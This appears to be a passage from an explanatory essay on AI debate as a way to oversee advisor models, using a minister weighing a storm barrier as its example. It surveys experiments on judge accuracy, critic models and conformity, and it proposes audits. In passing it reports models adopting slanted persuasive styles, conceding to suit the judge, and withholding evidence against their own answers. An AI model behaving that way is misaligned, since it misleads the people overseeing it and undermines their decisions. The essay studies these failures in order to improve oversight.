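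People chose the first speaker 67 per cent of the time when the first speaker used one of these styles, and 50 per cent of the time when the second speaker did. Half of that difference is the average shift towards the speaker using the style, which Liu and colleagues estimate at 8.6 points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

An effect of 8.6 points could cancel much of the benefit of a debate, which raised accuracy by 6.9 points in the COVID-19 experiment. But the 8.6-point effect may have been larger than it would be in an ordinary debate because of how the experiment was designed. The researchers selected for persuasive debates by keeping a rewritten debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other. In the debates that tested the effect of length, the longer side also got an extra supporting reason, which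 a judge might reasonably count in its favour. None of the four styles had a clear effect on its own, though all four estimates pointed the same way.

However, the models had no information about the individual judge. An AI advisor that has read a minister's speeches could adapt its style to that minister. Training against human judges might also produce more effective styles than the ones the researchers chose.

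Only 30 per cent of people correctly identified the side that was using a slanted style. They chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. Noticing the style may have protected them. But people were asked about it after they gave their verdict, so some may have called a side slanted because they had already rejected it.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more than style. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. They therefore favoured the first speaker in both cases, even when that speaker was wrong, which they did 59 per cent of the time. In the earlier debates on moral and contested questions, an AI judge had usually preferred the second speaker.

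The experiment cannot show how much of this difference came from speaking order. It used only four stories, and the side accusing the culprit always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. The stories in which that side spoke first may have been easier. Running each debate in both orders, as Kovařík and Carey suggest, would have separated the effect of speaking order from that of difficulty.

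The stories were hard. The innocent suspect in each debate was the one readers of the original mystery had most often accused, and the two accuracy figures average only about 52 per cent. People who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who cited other things, such as motive or opportunity. This is a reason to look for claims that evidence can settle, although people who had worked out the answer may also have found it easier to name the evidence.

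### Debate compared with a good answer

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in consultancy. The person is more likely to be given a correct answer, however, because a consultant, unlike an ordinary advisor, is assigned the wrong answer half the time.

The COVID-19 results allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. From the published counts, people were right about 84 per cent of the time after talking to a consultant who was right, and about 37 per cent of the time after talking to one who was wrong. If an advisor is right on a fraction *a* of questions, and people respond to it as they did to the consultants, they should be right on a fraction

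0.84*a* + 0.37(1 − *a*).

| How often the advisor is right | Accuracy of someone who questions it and then decides | Accuracy of someone who accepts its answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 75% | 80% |
| 90% | 79% | 90% |

People in that experiment were right 70 per cent of the time after a debate. A single advisor would therefore help as much as the debate if it were right on about 70 per cent of the questions, and more if it were right more often. People would probably trust an advisor more if they knew it was usually right, so its real advantage could be larger.

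The experiment on new technologies had a similar result. GPT-5.2 chose the right statement 84.9 per cent of the time before reading any debate, while people who had read one were right 57.6 per cent of the time. Most of them would have done better by copying GPT-5.2's answer. However, the experiment used established facts that were probably in the model's training data, and an AI advisor may be much less reliable about a barrier that nobody has built.

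Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested the comparison more directly by telling people that the model was usually but not always right. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each person had four questions, and the model's own answer was right on exactly three. Everyone could question the model freely, but half first read a short argument for each of the two possible answers.

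| How people reached an answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accepting the model's own answer | 75% |
| Reading both arguments, then questioning the model | 73% |
| Questioning the model only | 69% |

People who only questioned the model did significantly worse than the model. Those who also read both arguments did about as well as the model, but their advantage over people who only questioned it was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

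In 2025, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues posted the longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias*. In it, people who read the two arguments were more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong. They were also less inclined to side with the model in general. After the conversation, the odds they gave to the model's answer had risen roughly threefold on average, compared with fivefold for the other group. However, their confidence matched their accuracy less well, the opposite of what happened in the COVID-19 experiment.

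The effect on wrong answers came from an analysis the team had not planned in advance, so the result needs to be replicated. If the effect is real, a debate would give the minister some protection when the advisor is wrong, though it would not make the minister right more often overall. That could be worth having for a decision like the barrier, where one serious mistake matters more than average accuracy.

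Instead of watching a debate, people could check the advisor's answer themselves. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues showed 106 freelancers GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and had them spend about 20 minutes researching each one online. The freelancers were then right on 74 per cent of the questions, or 73 per cent if GPT-4 had also suggested what to look up. They would have been right on 75 per cent if they had accepted GPT-4's answers without checking.

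People became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it and took this as a sign that it was right. But in difficult subjects, a non-expert can easily search for 20 minutes without finding the fact that matters. Experts judged that only 39 per cent of the model's suggested questions would have led a non-expert towards the correct answer.

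An influential 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues had been more encouraging, because people working with a model beat both people and models working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its transcripts and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people did best when they talked to the model least. This suggests that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Another explanation may be that harder questions led to longer conversations. If the first explanation is right, the benefit depends on people knowing things the model does not, and it shrinks as models improve. A minister may still have knowledge of this kind, such as which local councils would fight the barrier in court.

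Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which people using debate or any other oversight method had done better than people who simply heard a leading model argue for its own chosen answer. Their own experiments used models from 2023 and only very short debates, so the results do not rule out a benefit from longer debates.

### How far a minister resembles these judges

Almost all the judges were members of the public whom researchers paid for a few minutes or hours of work. A minister has more time, a staff of experts and more reason to care about the answer. But a minister may also have promised voters a particular policy, such as building a barrier, and changing position in public is harder than changing an answer in an online survey. These differences could make ministers better or worse judges than the participants, and the experiments cannot show which.

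The participants in the experiment by Carro and colleagues also read at most 600 words per debate, whereas the documents for a storm barrier could fill a shelf. A longer debate can bring out more facts, but it also makes it easier for a misleading advisor to hide a weak claim.

Researchers choose questions with known answers so that they can mark the verdicts. Carro and colleagues avoided politically divisive subjects partly for this reason. In the experiments, one debater was also always defending the truth. In a real debate about the barrier, both advisors might be wrong, or neither might have proposed the best plan.

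Policy decisions also depend on values, which these experiments deliberately left out. *Empirical Progress on Debate* points out that debaters need to understand what a person values to know which arguments are relevant. Different people value different things, and what they say they want may not be what they would want after more thought. Even if the advisors agreed on every figure for the pumps and the river, the minister would still have to weigh the suburbs against the city centre.

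## What an official can check without retraining the advisors

A ministry can test beforehand whether a critic is likely to help, and it can arrange the debate so that less depends on the advisors' honesty, which the minister cannot improve.

### When a critic helped

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky and colleagues, studies when a debate between already trained models helps a weaker model judge their work. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic decides whether to agree with it. Both then argue for two rounds, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. This is fairer than ordinary consultancy because no model is assigned a false answer to defend.

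The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all of which a computer can mark. The debaters were stronger than the judge in each of the five pairings. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5 per cent of the puzzles alone, and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5 per cent.

Most solutions were correct, so a judge could look accurate by accepting everything. The team therefore scored judges by macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", this measure takes

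F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* counts the times the judge rightly gave that verdict, *FP* the times it wrongly gave it, and *FN* the times it should have given it but did not. Macro-F1 is the average of the two results. If 74 per cent of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts them all is right 74 per cent of the time but has a macro-F1 of only about 0.43.

The last column of the table gives the share of correct debate verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own, according to another model that reviewed the transcripts.

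| Debaters and judge | Task | No critic | With critic | Change in points | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.766 | 0.906 | +14.0 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.615 | 0.773 | +15.7 | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 0.777 | 0.791 | +1.4 | 31% |
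| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programs | 0.741 | 0.739 | −0.2 | 53% |

The last two changes could be due to chance. The first falls to 7.3 points when the judge gets simpler instructions, so the gains in the three successful pairings range from about 7 to 16 points.

In those three pairings, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it read the solution alone. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this. The successful judges also treated the critic's objections as claims to check, whereas the other two tended to summarize them.

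One programming task asked for a tree (a branching network) with *n* points and a given total for the sizes of its branches. The proposer's program rejected totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried little more than the examples in the problem and accepted the program. After the critic stated the correct minimum, the judge worked through a tree with three points, whose total must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

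In a similar objection to the gpt-oss judge, the critic wrote that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge incorrectly wrote that the program had a special rule for that case, and it accepted the program with 99 per cent confidence.

The checking may matter less than these examples suggest. In a June 2026 update, Elasky and colleagues measured the judges' recall, the share of cases of a given kind that a judge identifies. The Qwen3.5-35B judge nearly always seemed to check, yet its recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of the difference is probably because critics are more often wrong on hard problems. But the team suspects that much of the benefit came from judges agreeing with a better critic without checking. Both conditions also failed in the same two of the five pairings, so we can't tell from this sample which one matters more.

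Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When the team removed all later speeches, between 94 and 99 per cent of verdicts in the three successful pairings stayed the same. In tests on the programs, replacing the critic with a second proposer who offered its own solution gave the stronger Qwen judge no clear benefit and made the weaker one less accurate. A minister with time for one extra consultation should therefore ask the second advisor to check the first one's recommendation rather than make a separate one.

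A critic can also add much less when the judge is better. Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger Qwen3.5-122B raised the score without a critic from 0.692 to 0.805 but hardly changed the score with one, so the critic's contribution fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. A ministry with good hydrologists may therefore gain little from having advisors debate hydrology.

The update added three pairings on mathematics, and debate beat the proposer's lone defence in five of the eight settings overall. The gpt-oss pair gained from debate on mathematics but not on programs, so a result in one subject is a poor guide to another. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 after reading the solution with no defence, but the proposer's defence misled it and lowered its score to 0.682. Debate only brought the score back to 0.746. A ministry should therefore also compare debate with simply reading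 the recommendation.

In the comments on the post, a researcher objected that macro-F1 favours judges who use both verdicts about equally often, which could make debate look more effective than it is. The team replied with plain accuracy figures, which rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three successful pairings. The same researcher said that because the critic was free to agree, the setup was a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. That objection is fair if the aim is to test the theory of debate training, but a good grader would still be useful to a minister.

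### What a critic is worth

The critics mainly helped judges reject wrong solutions. To see what this could mean for a ministry, suppose that 70 per cent of the proposals it receives are sound, and that its officials accept 90 per cent of the sound ones and 40 per cent of the unsound ones. The chance that an accepted proposal is sound is

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.63 / 0.75 = 84 per cent.

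If a critic cuts the acceptance of unsound proposals from 40 to 31 per cent, this becomes

0.63 / (0.63 + 0.3 × 0.31) = 87 per cent.

Out of a thousand proposals, the ministry would accept 93 unsound ones instead of 120. But if the critic also makes officials so suspicious that they accept only 70 per cent of the sound proposals, the share of accepted proposals that are sound falls back to 84 per cent. The ministry would then have turned down 140 more sound proposals without improving that share.

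The best critics in the experiments did more than this invented one. The published counts imply that the Qwen3.5-35B judge accepted about 61 per cent of wrong programs without a critic and 33 per cent with one, while still accepting about 95 per cent of correct programs. The share of accepted programs that were correct rose from about 81 to 89 per cent. The gpt-oss judge accepted about 42 per cent of wrong programs with or without a critic.

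### An audit before the debate

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends testing for these conditions before relying on debate. A ministry could adapt the test as follows.

1. Staff collect questions to which they know the answers, and the first advisor answers each one.
2. The officials who will judge the real debate mark each answer right or wrong without help.
3. The second advisor marks the same answers.
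4. If the second advisor is clearly more accurate, the officials read its critiques of a fresh set of answers and mark those too.

Finally, the ministry should look separately at the cases where the second advisor was wrong. Officials who nearly always follow it in those cases are rubber-stamping its verdicts, and would do as well to adopt them without reading the debate.

The test needs many questions. If an advisor marks 75 per cent of 100 answers correctly, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so a gap of 5 points between the advisor and the officials could easily be due to chance.

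Finding suitable test questions is harder still, because nobody has a verified answer to whether a city should build a barrier. Only a few cities have storm barriers, and the advisors' training data probably includes how those turned out. A good decision can also end badly if an exceptional storm arrives in the first year. Staff can more easily check answers to smaller questions, such as how much water a pump moved at an existing site. But an advisor that does well on those may still be a poor critic of the whole recommendation, just as the gpt-oss critic helped with mathematics but not with programs.

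An answer key that looks objective can still be wrong. The team reviewed BigCodeBench, a popular set of 1,140 programming problems, and found faults in 57 per cent of them. One problem asked for a series of dates including both the first day and the last. From 1 to 10 January there are ten, but the automatic test accepted only nine. In earlier experiments on the uncorrected problems, judges saw some programs that the tests had marked wrong. Of these, they accepted 90 per cent after a debate, compared with 30 per cent after reading the program alone. The team traced the difference largely to the faulty problems. A ministry with a bad answer key could likewise reject a useful critic or trust a harmful one. Reviewers are likely to disagree more about whether a past flood scheme succeeded than about the number of days in a date range.

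The team hypothesizes that debate is useful on questions without checkable answers, but did not test this. For the barrier, the minister can at most learn from the audit which parts of the argument the second advisor is good at criticizing.

### Checks for questions without known answers

Other precautions need no answer key. Each partly replaces something that a debate between finished advisors lacks.

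| Check | What it partly replaces | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Collect both answers before any exchange | The rule that debaters commit to an answer first | Tested on groups of AI models |
| Let advisors choose sides or concede | The freedom to defend the truth | Tested with AI judges |
| Repeat the debate with sides swapped | The equal strength of opponents in self-play | Tested on legal cases with AI judges |
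| Use advisors from different developers | A critic with practice at finding the proposer's mistakes | Shared errors tested, effect on debates only reasoned |
| Demand claims that staff can verify | The penalty for an exposed lie | Partly tested |
| Score past forecasts | Repeated rewards for being right | Only reasoned |
| Ask vendors how they trained the advisor | Knowledge of what earned the advisor its rewards | Only reasoned |

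#### Separate answers first

An advisor that sees the other's answer may adopt it. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), models answered questions alone, then answered again after being told that several other models all preferred a different answer. When they dropped a correct answer, they mostly switched to the group's answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models conform most on the tasks that are hardest for them, which are also where a minister most needs a second opinion.

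Reading one another's work can have the same effect. In *POIROT* (2026), AI agents voted on which of them had caused a failure, first independently and then after reading each agent's assessment of its own work. Unanimous votes became more common in all nine comparisons. On one set of tasks, about teams of trading agents, accuracy fell by 49 percentage points for both models reported.

Telling the advisors to stand firm is a poor remedy. According to the review of earlier work in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), measures that help models resist wrong answers from their peers generally also make them less willing to accept right ones. Collecting each advisor's answer before the discussion avoids this trade-off, because the minister still has the original answers afterwards.

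Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, explain how discussion can rescue or ruin a larger panel. In their model, an agent that disagrees with the majority hides its view with probability *c*. If it does so, it comes to hold the majority's answer itself with probability *a*. If it speaks up, the resulting disagreement leads agents to reconsider, and γ measures how much more often this corrects an answer than spoils it. Starting from a wrong consensus, a small correct minority grows if

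(1 − *c*)γ > *ca*, or *c* < γ / (γ + *a*).

With γ = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, the minority can win only if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55 per cent of the time. In tests on AI teams, telling the agents to answer honestly made them hide disagreement less often and increased the benefit of discussion. The threshold does not apply to two advisors, since neither faces a majority. But the reasoning models in these tests tended to share evidence for their own answer and withhold evidence against it, and two advisors could easily do the same. The minister can ask each advisor to include in its first answer the best evidence against its own recommendation.

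Separate answers cannot help when both advisors make the same mistake, as models from different companies often do.

#### Free choice of sides

When an advisor is allowed to agree with its opponent, its disagreement gives the minister information. In the published counts for the Qwen3.5-122B critic, about 26 per cent of the programs it reviewed were wrong. About 85 per cent of the programs it objected to were wrong, compared with 9 per cent of those it endorsed. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained almost never conceded, so its objections gave much less information.

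Agreement from other critics was less reliable. About a quarter of the puzzle solutions that the Claude Opus 4.6 critic endorsed were wrong. All five critics missed real flaws more often than they reported false ones.

Advisors may also choose the side they expect the minister to like. In experiments by Carro and colleagues on moral and contested questions, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash more readily gave up their own positions to suit the judge when they had no opponent, while the two OpenAI models did so more when they had one. Adding an opponent therefore does not reliably prevent this, and the minister should not reveal any preference until both advisors have chosen a side.

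A concession late in a conversation can mean less than agreement at the start. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, asked models to decide hard legal cases and then showed them an argument for the other side. In one setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed its decision 11 per cent of the time when it saw only the case and the argument, and 55 per cent of the time when the conversation also included its earlier decision. GPT-5.1 tended to reverse less often when its earlier decision was included. If an advisor concedes, staff can put the same question and argument to it in a new conversation and see whether it still agrees.

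#### Swapping sides

When nobody knows the right answer, the minister can still find out whether the verdict depends on who is arguing. One advisor argues for the barrier and the other against it, then they swap sides and argue again. If the case for the barrier wins both times, its success does not depend on one advisor's skill. If the same advisor wins both times, the verdicts mostly reflect the advisors' skill rather than the merits of the barrier.

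Suttle and Lillis tested whether an advocate's skill affects who wins, using 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The human judges had disagreed in every case, so no answer was uncontroversially right. Four AI models acted as advocates, and 20 versions of other and similar models acted as judges. Each advocate argued a randomly assigned side, so if skill made no difference, each would win about half the time. The stronger advocate in a pair won between 58 and 71 per cent of the time on average, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairings, it won between 63 and just over 90 per cent of the time.

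Giving the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case narrowed these differences only slightly, so weaker advocates seem to have lost partly because they argued less well, not just because they missed a point.

In the earlier example of two unequal advisors, the right side won 73 per cent of the time when the stronger advisor defended it and 46 per cent when the weaker one did. If the advisors swap sides for a second debate, and the minister's errors in the two debates are independent, the results are as follows.

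| Result of the two debates | Probability |
|---|---|
| The right position wins both | 0.73 × 0.46 = 34% |
| The wrong position wins both | 0.27 × 0.54 = 15% |
| The same advisor wins both | 52% |

When one position wins both debates, it is right about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for the winner of a single debate. But more than half of the time, the minister gets no clear answer. That is still useful, because a single debate would have produced a winner and hidden the uncertainty.

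A consistent result can also come from the minister's own opinion. A minister who already wants the barrier may choose it twice whatever the advisors say. If the minister writes down a provisional decision before the first debate, staff can see whether the arguments changed it, although this won't remove the bias.

A judge can also seem consistent because it weighs the arguments poorly. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, the smallest OpenAI model in the legal tests, seemed to be among the judges least influenced by the advocates' skill. But when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, it changed its verdict in 58 per cent of cases, so it was probably not weighing the arguments well enough for skill to matter. Across all the judges, this share ranged from 11 to 58 per cent. A ministry that uses an AI model to summarize or judge a debate should therefore vary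 the order as well as the sides. It can also have both advisors submit each round at the same time, so that neither has the last word.

#### Different developers

A critic from another developer should catch more mistakes, because rival companies' models share fewer errors than copies of one model do, and one company cannot secretly instruct both advisors. But Elasky and colleagues only tested pairings within a single model family, so their results do not show whether such a critic works better. It might notice different flaws, or it might explain them in a way that helps the judge less. Models from different developers are also more likely to be unequally matched, which is a reason to combine this check with swapping sides.

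#### Claims that staff can test

A minister can refuse to count any claim that staff cannot check, even without being able to penalize an advisor's lies the way debate training does. This rule would exclude "The pumps are inadequate" but allow "In January 1995 the river carried more water in a day than these pumps can move," if the ministry has the records.

The experiments on programs and puzzles support this approach. In the most useful objections, the critic gave an input on which a program failed or an example that broke a proposed rule. But a specific objection can still be false. One critic traced a correct program by hand, skipped a step and reported the wrong result. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the trace. A judge who ran the program would have found the error at once.

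Checking can also fail because the advisor chooses what to check. On the puzzles, judges who accepted a wrong solution had almost always adopted the proposer's rule and tested it only on the proposer's terms. On the programs, they had run only the debaters' tests in 35 to 70 per cent of such cases, depending on the pairing. An advisor might likewise offer figures for three wet winters in which the pumps would have coped. Staff who confirm those figures have checked the advisor's arithmetic but not its choice of winters, so they should try a fourth that neither advisor mentioned. Asking each advisor which fact, if false, would reverse its recommendation also helps staff decide where to spend their time.

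This check is least useful for claims about the future and for arguments that rest on hundreds of assumptions, where every figure may be correct and the conclusion still wrong.

#### Track records and training

A ministry can ask its advisors for forecasts on smaller matters, such as whether a contractor will meet a deadline or how high the river will rise next month, and score the forecasts when the results come in. Over time, the scores give the ministry some of the information that a judge would use to assign rewards in training. Scoring does not give the advisors a reason to be accurate unless their makers compete for the ministry's business and care about the scores.

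A ministry would need a long record to tell a good forecaster from a mediocre one. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing an advisor that is right 80 per cent of the time from one that is right 70 per cent would take roughly 300 yes-or-no forecasts from each. Companies may withdraw a model before it has made that many. Suttle and Lillis had to switch to a newer version of Gemini partway through their study because Google had retired the one they started with. Testing advisors on questions that have already been settled could be faster, but the fair ones are those settled after an advisor's training ended, because it may already know the earlier outcomes. A good record of forecasting river levels is also only weak evidence that an advisor's judgement is sound on a barrier that will stand for a century.

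Finally, the minister can ask each vendor how it trained the advisor:

- Did verdicts on debates determine any of the model's rewards, and who or what gave those verdicts?
- Did the company reward the model for attacking correct answers?
- Does the model still learn from its conversations, including the ministry's?

If an advisor was trained through debate, that is some reason to trust its first answers, though not its criticism of a rival. If it wasn't, the official has to rely more on the other checks. Vendors may refuse to say how they trained an advisor, or may describe their methods too vaguely to be useful. A ministry can require disclosure in the contract, but even a complete answer would only describe what the company rewarded, which may differ from what the model learned.
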